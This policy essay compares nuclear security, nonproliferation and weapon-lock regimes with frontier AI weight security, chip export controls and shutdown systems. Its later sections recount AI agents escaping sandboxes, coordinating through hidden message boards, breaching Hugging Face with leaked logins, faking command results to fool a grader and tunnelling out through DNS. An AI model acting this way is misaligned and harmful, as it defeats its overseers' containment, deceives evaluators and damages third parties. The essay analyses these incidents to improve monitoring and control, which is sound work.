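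ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) summarises both companies' replies. OpenAI pointed to its multiple layers of protection. Anthropic agreed that defending against states needs more investment and called it a shared task for government and industry. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* notes that the *Financial Times* had no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

If the rating is right, progress has been slow. In May 2024 RAND listed seven measures for companies to take first, including keeping all copies of the weights in a few monitored places, giving fewer people access and setting up insider-threat programmes. It thought all seven were feasible within a year. Six of them belong to SL3 or lower, and two and a half years later the two best-known developers had apparently not completed SL3.

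### How states guard nuclear material

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material has been in force since 1987. At first it mainly covered civilian material in international transport, and since 2016 an amendment has extended it to civilian material and facilities inside each country. The convention sorts material into three categories by type and weight.

| Category | Plutonium | Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | Protection required in storage during international transport |
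|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 kg or more | 5 kg or more | Everything in Category II, plus access only for people whose trustworthiness the authorities have checked, and guards in close contact with a response force |
| II | Between 500 g and 2 kg | Between 1 kg and 5 kg | Constant surveillance, and a physical barrier with few, controlled entrances |
| III | 15 g to 500 g | 15 g to 1 kg | An area with controlled access |

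The strictest security category for nuclear material starts at 2 kilograms of plutonium, a quarter of the 8 kilograms that IAEA inspectors count as enough for a bomb. This leaves a margin in case a thief steals from more than one place. AI companies get a rougher margin by acting once they can no longer rule out a dangerous capability.

IAEA guidance advises each state to write down what attackers its guards must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons and possible inside help. Specialists call this description a design basis threat, and RAND's levels are in effect five such threats, ordered from weakest to strongest. In the nuclear case, a government with access to secret intelligence defines the threat and sends police or soldiers when the alarm sounds. An AI company has to guess what foreign spies can do, so Rosen wants the US government to share classified assessments with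 the developers.

International rules for protecting nuclear material are weaker than they appear, and states guard their plutonium mostly because they don't want to lose it. The IAEA's guidance is advisory, and its experts review a country's nuclear security only by invitation. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material excludes military stocks, which contain most of the world's bomb-usable material.

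### Grading by quantity and by capability

Measuring plutonium by weight makes sense because a bomb needs a minimum amount. With a model, however, every complete copy holds the full capability, and a thief with one can make a thousand more. Each copy therefore needs the same protection, which is why RAND advises keeping few copies.

AI companies therefore base a model's security on what the model can do. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* describes the March 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, under which the company would add security before releasing a model that could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical and biological weapons. That May, Anthropic tightened protection of a new Claude model because it could not rule out that the model could help someone make biological weapons.

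This approach has a timing problem. Developers can test a model's capabilities only once its weights exist and could be stolen, whereas the manager of a nuclear store knows what material is coming before it arrives. A company can't put up a shielded building in the weeks between a worrying test and a release, so it has to build for the model it expects to have in two or three years. Because developers know training compute in advance, it is more useful for deciding how to guard a model than for deciding whether to release it.

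The danger of a stolen model also changes over time. Plutonium stolen thirty years ago would still work in a bomb, but a frontier model from 2024 now gives a thief little that free models don't. A given set of weights may need protection for only a few years, unless the public models that overtake it are dangerous too.

### Noticing a theft

In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a nuclear plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium. He took small amounts over several months because he knew the plant wrote off about 3% of its material as ordinary losses. Nobody noticed, and police caught him by chance when they arrested some of his acquaintances for a different theft.

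The uranium missing from Podolsk escaped notice, but it left a shortage that better scales and stricter accounts would have revealed. Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so the owner can only look for signs of the copying itself, such as an odd login or a burst of outgoing data, and a skilled intruder tries to remove these. RAND says that most intrusions by the most advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. The lack of evidence that China has stolen a frontier model is therefore only weak reassurance.

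Police recovered the uranium Smirnov stole, but a company that recovers stolen weights cannot know how many other copies exist, so protection depends almost entirely on preventing the theft. Nuclear sites try to delay a thief, once an alarm sounds, for longer than the response force takes to arrive. Limits on how fast data can leave a network apply the same principle to weights. They extend a theft from half an hour to three weeks, which gives the security team a chance to notice and cut the connection.

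### What made firms comply in other industries

In a later RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked at how to get companies to adopt such measures. They compared American security rules in seven industries, including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and health care, and held 17 interviews with people from government, AI companies and the security profession.

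Firms in these industries had tended to spend too little on security when outsiders would suffer most of the harm, or when competitors were also saving money on it. Regulators and industry bodies gave them reasons to spend more. A nuclear power station operator can lose the licence it needs to run the plant, and a defence contractor can lose its contracts. The US health department publishes a list of data breaches that affect more than 500 patients, known in the industry as the "wall of shame". Regulators seldom used their harshest penalties and usually gave firms a plan and a deadline for fixing problems.

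Promises to meet standards worked poorly without outside checks. For years the health department relied largely on hospitals and insurers to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic protections for electronic records. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found some without multifactor login. It now requires many of them to pass an independent assessment before winning a contract. Electricity companies also partly ignored their industry's voluntary standards. In 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history, Congress authorized penalties for violations.

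Outside checks can also fail. Some of the automated scanners that test payment companies missed known flaws, so insecure firms got certificates. The health department lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose. The authority behind the chemical rules expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce them.

These chemical rules are the closest to the nuclear categories because they applied only to sites holding more than set quantities of dangerous chemicals. Each site had to meet 18 security goals in whatever way suited it, and officials reviewed its plan. Mitch and colleagues find that flexible goals encourage firms to think about security, while detailed instructions are easier to check but can lead firms to treat security as a checklist. Flexible goals seem better suited to AI, where attack methods change quickly and there are few enough frontier developers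 for skilled reviewers to study each one. But reviewers would have to keep up with these changes, and officials did not revise the cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites for more than a decade.

Mitch and colleagues set out four options for AI without choosing one. In the strictest, Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department to regulate developers above certain levels of training compute. Government hackers would test the developers' defences, and the institute could fine a company or suspend its operations. In the second, the government would demand good security only from companies that sell AI to federal agencies. In the third, the industry would certify its own members. The mildest is voluntary cooperation, in which officials might share intelligence, test systems on request and help screen employees.

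They argue that the choice depends on how dangerous one expects frontier AI to be, and rate only the strictest option as likely to produce defences that can withstand hostile states. They judged this by analogy, because so few security failures become public that they could tell only which rules firms had obeyed, not which had made them safer. But judging by the *Financial Times* report, voluntary cooperation looks inadequate for keeping out China. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the newspaper that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

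### What better security costs

A company that protects its weights benefits even if its rivals leave theirs exposed, because it keeps a valuable asset to itself. Weight security is therefore one of the easiest standards for a company to adopt alone. Yet the leading developers still don't protect their weights well enough, largely because security slows research. Rosen lists several necessary changes, including cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can see.

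Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next model suggests how much security work can slow a release. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Dario Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the top American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models trail by six to 12 months.

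By those figures, six weeks is roughly 12% to 23% of the American lead over China. Suppose a theft would wipe out that whole lead. If a six-week delay lowers the chance of theft by 12 to 23 percentage points, it preserves as much of the lead, on average, as it uses up. That seems a reasonable trade for a government worried about China. It is less attractive to the company, because American competitors gain six weeks on it, and the Chinese theft it prevents would not have helped them. The company also would not pay for most of the damage if someone used its stolen model in an attack.

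## Limits on passing models and chips to others

Most AI capability spreads without theft. Developers publish weights, companies sell chips or rent out time on them, and customers train their own models on the outputs of models they pay to use. People who want to limit this spread usually start from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

### What each side promised in the NPT

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify, and a country that first tests a bomb later can't join them. The five are the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China.

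Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognized nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any other state make them. The other members promise not to make or receive such weapons or seek help in making them. They also accept IAEA inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material, which the treaty does not require of the five.

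In return, the other members keep the right to use nuclear energy, and all members promise the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses. Every member also promises to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. In practice this is a promise by the five nuclear-weapon states, and it has no deadline.

States without nuclear weapons had another reason to join the treaty. *AI for Peace* (Roberts, 2019) explains that the superpowers convinced them they would be safer if fewer countries had nuclear weapons, even though some would keep theirs. A state gets that benefit from its neighbours' restraint whether or not the five nuclear-weapon states disarm, which may be why the treaty still has 191 members.

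The promise to disarm has weakened. In May 2026 the members' five-yearly review ended without agreement for the third time in a row. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the first draft of the final document included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely, but the principle was gone by the fourth draft. A dispute over Iran ended the last attempt at consensus, but Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five not to assume that other states will keep their side of the bargain regardless.

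### How nuclear suppliers agreed what to sell

The NPT also forbids members to sell nuclear material, or equipment specially made to produce it, to a state outside the five unless the IAEA can inspect the material. The treaty doesn't list this equipment, so the main exporters began to draw up a list in 1971. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device with the help of technology it had received for peaceful purposes. Seven exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, then met in London to tighten the rules. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose own history of the group appears in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

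The group keeps two lists. The "Trigger List" covers things made for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants. Since 1992, a state outside the five has had to accept inspection of all its nuclear activities, not just the item it is buying, before members will sell it anything significant on this list. The second list covers dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses. The group added it after Iraq, an NPT member, bought uncontrolled dual-use goods and used them to build controlled ones.

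These rules aren't legally binding in themselves. Each government applies them through its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. When one government refuses a dual-use sale, it notifies the others, who consult it before approving the same sale, so a buyer can't simply go to another supplier. The group reports that its members have refused few NPT members, and that almost all refusals concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. Most buyers can therefore still trade if they meet the controls' conditions.

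### Published weights

A developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so a common standard has to apply before publication. The standard would require the developer to fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks and test the result. If the model crossed an agreed threshold, the developer would keep the weights private and let people use the model only through its own servers. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) mentions this kind of access, through an application programming interface (API), as a way to keep advanced AI at arm's length from its users.

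The United States has no such rule. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. But it covered only closed-weight models, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains. A company therefore needed a licence to send such a model's weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for the whole world. The Trump administration never enforced the requirement and formally removed it in November 2026.

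On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed broader controls in a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describe four kinds of treatment.

| Treatment under the draft | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Ban | AI with strong abilities to attack computers, escape test environments or copy itself; models trained on the most sensitive national data; frontier agents for the military or critical infrastructure |
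| Licence | Models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training or a top-ten ranking; tools that find software flaws; AI chip designs; large computing clusters |
| Automatic licence | Exports involving open-source AI, and possibly models that a Chinese company runs on its own servers abroad |
| No licence | Technology that is already public |

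Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs without a licence. The consultation closed on 15 November. In the meantime, exporters must register any transfer of the listed technologies before making it (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026).

The automatic licence suggests that Beijing does not want to stop open release, which has won Chinese companies trust and users around the world. The ban could matter more for safety, because it would apparently prevent the developer of an unpublished Chinese model with Astra's hacking skills from releasing the weights. The United States has no such limit on publication based on capability. Other parts of the draft have little to do with danger. A model can need a licence because it is popular enough to rank in the top ten, and the draft also covers solar panel technology.

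### Chips, sold and rented

Belfield outlines a possible common standard for chips, the "Secure Chips Agreement". Members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that regulate frontier AI and pass inspection by a new international agency. This copies the NPT's condition for selling nuclear equipment. Each chip would have a unique identity in a shared registry, which could start with reports from six companies. Whoever last held a chip would be responsible if it disappeared. Later, chips might also transmit their location or block certain uses.

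The existing American controls began in October 2022 with the narrower aim of keeping advanced chips from China. But Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rented time on them in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, now requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*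 (2026) repeats a TechCrunch calculation that the limit equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

That limit is low for training. If each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese company could rent just under the limit at each of several data centres, but BIS counts the chips together if the sites share work as a single system, as they would have to do to train one large model. Finished models can run at separate sites that serve separate customers without sharing work. The rule should therefore do more to stop Chinese companies training new frontier models on rented chips than to stop them selling access to existing ones.

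The rule also makes exporters do much of the checking. If a foreign data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. A separate provision, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires a licence to send any advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which resembles the start of Belfield's registry.

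BIS may not have the legal power to do all this. It had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which Congress has not passed. Yet BIS now maintains that much of this renting has been illegal since 2023. American policy on direct sales has also wavered. In January 2026, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. A Chinese company might get a licence to buy the same model of chip that it can no longer freely rent in Malaysia.

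### Distillation

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, lets a company copy much of a rival model's skill without getting its weights. The company still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it on, so distillation is better for catching up than for taking the lead.

Collecting a model's answers in bulk can be cheap. At RAND's 2024 figure of about half a cent per 750 words, ten million answers of that length would cost $50,000. Even at a hundred times that price, they would cost $5 million, compared with $78 million for training GPT-4.

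A common standard would require developers to identify their largest customers, look for accounts that seem to be collecting training data, and warn one another about the accounts they close. Detection is hard because each question may look ordinary, and a copier can spread the work over thousands of accounts. So far developers have relied mainly on contracts that forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation (Trivium China Podcast, *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*).

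Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, has no good nuclear parallel. A country doesn't learn how to make plutonium by buying electricity from its neighbour's reactor, but a customer can use every answer from an AI model as training material. This weakens the case for API access as the safe alternative to publishing weights, because a developer that cuts off a customer for misusing the API can't take back the answers it has already given.

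### How concentrated the supply chain is

Belfield argues that frontier AI should be easier to control than nuclear technology because fewer companies make what it needs. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on three or fewer companies, and some on only one. Those companies are in the United States and its partners Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips would be subject to controls, so the controls would not affect ordinary electronics. Advanced AI chips also go out of date too quickly for a country to stockpile them for long.

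The comparison is somewhat too favourable to AI. Nuclear dual-use goods are controlled less strictly than items on the Trigger List, since many factories make them for other purposes. An advanced AI chip, designed for a data centre, is more like a Trigger List item. But Belfield's basic point still holds, because chip production depends on every step in the chain, so one missing machine is enough to stop it.

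Horowitz and Kahn, writing in AI Frontiers, reply that concentration today does not make an input scarce in the way that plutonium is. They call the nuclear regime an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. They argue that chips do not meet this condition because smugglers have moved large numbers to China and Chinese manufacturers have every incentive to learn to make their own. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips that a developer needs. In 2024, Belfield thought that smuggling was small and that Chinese self-sufficiency was years or decades away. He said little about chip rental, which turned out to be a large gap in the controls.

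Critics also argue that AI becomes more useful by degrees, whereas even a crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position. It therefore makes sense to stop every state from building its first bomb. But if a free model slightly behind the frontier is good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, keeping the best chips from a rival prevents much less.

Evidence from American business supports them on this. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House of Representatives committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the examples. The chairs want to bar such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure,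 and warn that removing them later would take years. So after four years of American controls on chip exports to China, Chinese models are good enough that American companies choose them even though they could buy from OpenAI or Anthropic.

However, commercial adoption doesn't prove that dangerous abilities have spread. A model can be excellent at customer service and still be unable to break into a hardened browser. Adoption also doesn't show that chips no longer matter. Chinese companies went to the trouble and expense of renting American chips abroad, which they probably wouldn't have done if they could do as well without them.

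The two sides disagree more about the nuclear analogy than about what chip controls can do. Horowitz and Kahn accept that such controls delay competitors, and the narrow supply chain Belfield describes is a reason to expect a longer delay. Neither argument gives reason to hope that controls can permanently keep a given capability from others, as the NPT has mostly done with the bomb. Limiting chips is worthwhile if governments and companies use the delay, for example to secure their software against the attacks that the next free model will make easy.

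Concentration also helps only if the suppliers want the same thing. The London meetings of 1975 worked because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from third countries. In AI, the United States restricts chip exports largely to hold back China, which is the leading source of strong open-weight models. A suppliers' group of American allies could restrict the hardware, but it could not restrict Chinese weights.

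### The fairness objection

States outside such a group may suspect that it exists to protect its members' lead. The Soviet Union saw the first American plan for nuclear control this way. In 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed placing dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, and Bernard Baruch took a stricter version to the United Nations. The authority would own or manage every plant that could contribute to a bomb, and no great power could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

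Soviet diplomats wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls were set up. Under Baruch's timetable, their country would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its own bomb program while the Americans still had their bombs. If the plan then collapsed, the Americans would still know how to build more. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted that December, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

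Belfield concedes that critics may say his chip agreement, like the NPT, unfairly divides those allowed to hold a dangerous capability from those who are not. He expects resentment from large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. China's draft has drawn similar complaints. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that Beijing has given itself the means to slow or stop the flow of its technology whenever it likes, and that both AI powers now want control over technology that other countries depend on.

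The NPT partly addressed this objection by offering help with nuclear energy in exchange for restraint. Roberts proposes a similar exchange for AI, in which countries that accept controls would receive help with uses such as medicine and agriculture. However, India and Pakistan used technology from an American nuclear sharing programme in their early weapons work, and AI's benefits are even harder to separate from its dangers than those of nuclear technology.

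API access is probably the closest AI equivalent to selling electricity without the enrichment plant, but the buyer remains dependent on the seller's government. Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department later lifted the restrictions, but a hospital or ministry abroad that had built its work around either model would have reason to prefer Chinese model weights that nobody can switch off. An AI bargain that relied on API access would need a guarantee of supply that the seller would have to honour even during a dispute.

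An agreement to limit the spread of models and chips would also need a counterpart to the NPT's promise to disarm. Export controls impose no obligations on the countries that are ahead. A baseline standard for every frontier developer is fairer in this respect, because the tests, security rules and limits on release would fall first on the American and Chinese companies with the strongest models. The NPT, by contrast, requires inspections in the countries without nuclear weapons. History gives little reason to expect that the leaders will agree to such a standard. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute.

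## Locks, joint authorisation and shutdown

Even if a ban on spreading nuclear weapons or AI models worked perfectly, some parties would still have them. Nuclear powers still have to prevent accidents and unauthorised use, and AI developers have to keep their models from doing damage during training and testing.

### Codes, paired officers and circuits that break

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code. Before these locks existed, an American general with nuclear weapons under his command could in practice use them without an order. American officials also worried about the weapons they kept in NATO allies' countries, because they thought some of those allies were unstable. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for all American nuclear weapons in Europe. The most advanced type takes a 12-digit code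 and disables the weapon after several wrong attempts.

With such a lock, one party can hold a weapon while another decides whether anyone may use it. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory but no operational control over it, because Russia ran the locks and the command system.

American commanders resisted PALs for years, fearing that a lock would jam in a crisis. According to the nuclear safety expert Bruce Blair, the Air Force set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and kept them that way until 1977. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a missile, which does not directly contradict Blair's account. In 1981 about half of American nuclear weapons still had only mechanical locks.

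The two-person rule guards against a single disloyal or unstable insider. When a launch order reaches a Minuteman crew, two officers compare its code with one in a sealed envelope, which is kept in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one of the locks. If the codes match, the officers turn their keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another launch centre must do the same. These steps verify that the order is genuine, but they do not check whether the decision to launch is sane. The president can make that decision alone, and the Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

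Codes and paired officers don't help if a bomber crashes and stray current reaches the detonators. Engineers therefore put a barrier around the firing electronics and add a "strong link", usually a motor-driven switch that stays open until it receives a particular pattern of signals. A typical pattern has 24 steps, and some switches stop working after a single wrong step. If each step could take two values and an accident produced them at random, the chance of a match would be about 1 in 17 million (2²⁴). Engineers also add a "weak link", such as a capacitor, that fails at a lower temperature than the strong link, so a fire disables the weapon before the switch might give way.

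### The same controls for AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by using software, often for hours without a person watching. Developers usually run it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and should give it access only to what each job needs. For dangerous tests, they also disconnect the sandbox from the internet.

Joint approval already exists in ordinary computing. Amazon's cloud service lets a customer require a set number of named people to approve a sensitive operation before it runs. An AI company could require the same before anyone gives a model internet access or switches off its monitoring. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has a weaker version in which another model reviews risky actions and blocks them or asks the user.

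The remaining control is a person or system with the authority to halt a run and a working switch to do it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had sandboxes and network restrictions, but its ability to halt runs was much less developed.

### The Hugging Face break-in

That summer OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. As usual in such tests, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, a package store inside OpenAI's network that was connected to the internet. Many of the agents used the same login.

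OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble to training runs in May. On 12 May an agent that couldn't download a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own. Within two weeks, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with information from these notes.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. An alarm went off the next day. The staff on call traced it to the test, saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. The run continued for another week, until the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the known flaw and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

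By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board, this time written into folder names. They guessed that Hugging Face might host answers to their test. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them for the others. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI realised that the intruders were its own agents only after another alarm on 19 July and a day of investigation.

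The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of the agents already had the answer they needed, because they had worked out how the test generated it. But some had read in the test's published paper that the grader would also check how they got the answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check, so the effort did not improve their scores.

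OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked on this project as a METR contractor, study about 1,300 transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity and the research model for most of the rest. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some ended their own runs so that others could see how the grader reacted. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent faked the result of a command, although the cases the investigators saw were obvious trials of the technique. The agents were trying to deceive the automatic grader and seldom tried to deceive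 people.

The investigators had agreed with OpenAI not to judge its safeguards. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them admitting that they might not have noticed if it had lied. This reliance matters more for the findings about motives than for the head count, which depends less on a model's interpretation.

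### What was missing

Several controls failed at once. The shared login worked like one key for every warhead, and the agents that were supposed to be isolated could all reach a service with a way out. OpenAI had focused on monitoring the training runs and staff uses it considered riskiest, so it did not monitor the reasoning of every agent that used tools.

The most damaging gap was probably that no rule required staff to stop a run after an unexplained breach. On 27 June the staff on call knew that agents were communicating where they shouldn't, and they left the test running. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed signals. One OpenAI team had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July crash didn't understand the significance of these signs.

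Stopping the run in June would not have ruled out a repeat, because another run of the same research model could have started the same way. The model had been trained while the message board and the internet route were open, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded it for probing its surroundings.

OpenAI calls the break-in an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between them. That is hard to accept because the agents' habits had been forming for two months before the attack. Another OpenAI model escaped in September. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, counts the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though he is suing the company and so has reason to count generously.

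### From a two-hour stop to a 35-second one

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. In August, alongside the two-week training pause, it introduced a new rule. If its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the teams on call have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June the run had continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The new rule makes pausing the default when the teams are unsure, much as a warhead's weak link is designed to fail in heat and disable the warhead.

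OpenAI then replayed the July activity with its new monitoring switched on. The monitoring produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but it was not a hard test because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done.

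On 20 September, an agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the Domain Name System (DNS), the service that turns web addresses into numbers, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. It first asked for the capital of France, got "Paris", and sent 18 more questions. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person was looking at it three minutes later.

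Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the switch then failed to stop the run automatically, which left staff unsure whether the run should have stopped. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, as The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports.

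On 9 November OpenAI announced a central halt system called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job gets an identity number, and any job that runs agents also needs an approved safety case. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. To stop a job, a person or a monitoring system withdraws its permission, and the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. The delay exists because the software stores recent permissions for a short time to cope with the number of requests. If Control Room fails, nobody gets any output.

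In September, about two hours and 50 minutes passed between the breach and the stop. With Control Room and an immediate decision, this would take about 19 minutes, nearly all of it spent on detection. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results for the system or figures on how often the company has used it.

OpenAI's closest equivalent to joint authorisation is its reviews before wider use, which it described on 18 November. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust the model. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that once staff begin using a model, they can connect it to the wider internet, the company's messages and its code. Much more then depends on how the model behaves, so the review before staff use decides when good behaviour can replace some of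 the isolation.

Less than a month after Astra's release, OpenAI cancelled its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported that in internal tests the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. The cancellation shows that OpenAI's own tests can stop a release. But Sam Altman also said that the model would not have been good for users, so cancelling it served OpenAI's commercial interest as well as safety. Blocking a model that customers wanted would be stronger evidence of the reviewers' independence.

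### A lock against something that looks for another way out

Strong links protect a warhead against accidents such as lightning strikes. The signal patterns that open them are not secret, because they only need to be unlikely to occur by accident. AI containment has to withstand deliberate attack, as a permissive action link (PAL) does, because OpenAI's agents read the test's paper and code and planned around what they found.

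A PAL also allows only a few attempts, whereas a developer may run thousands of agents. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 1,200 succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

If AI agents share a message board, once one finds a way out of its sandbox, all of them can use it. Giving each job its own login and keeping agents from communicating therefore matter as much as the strength of any single sandbox.

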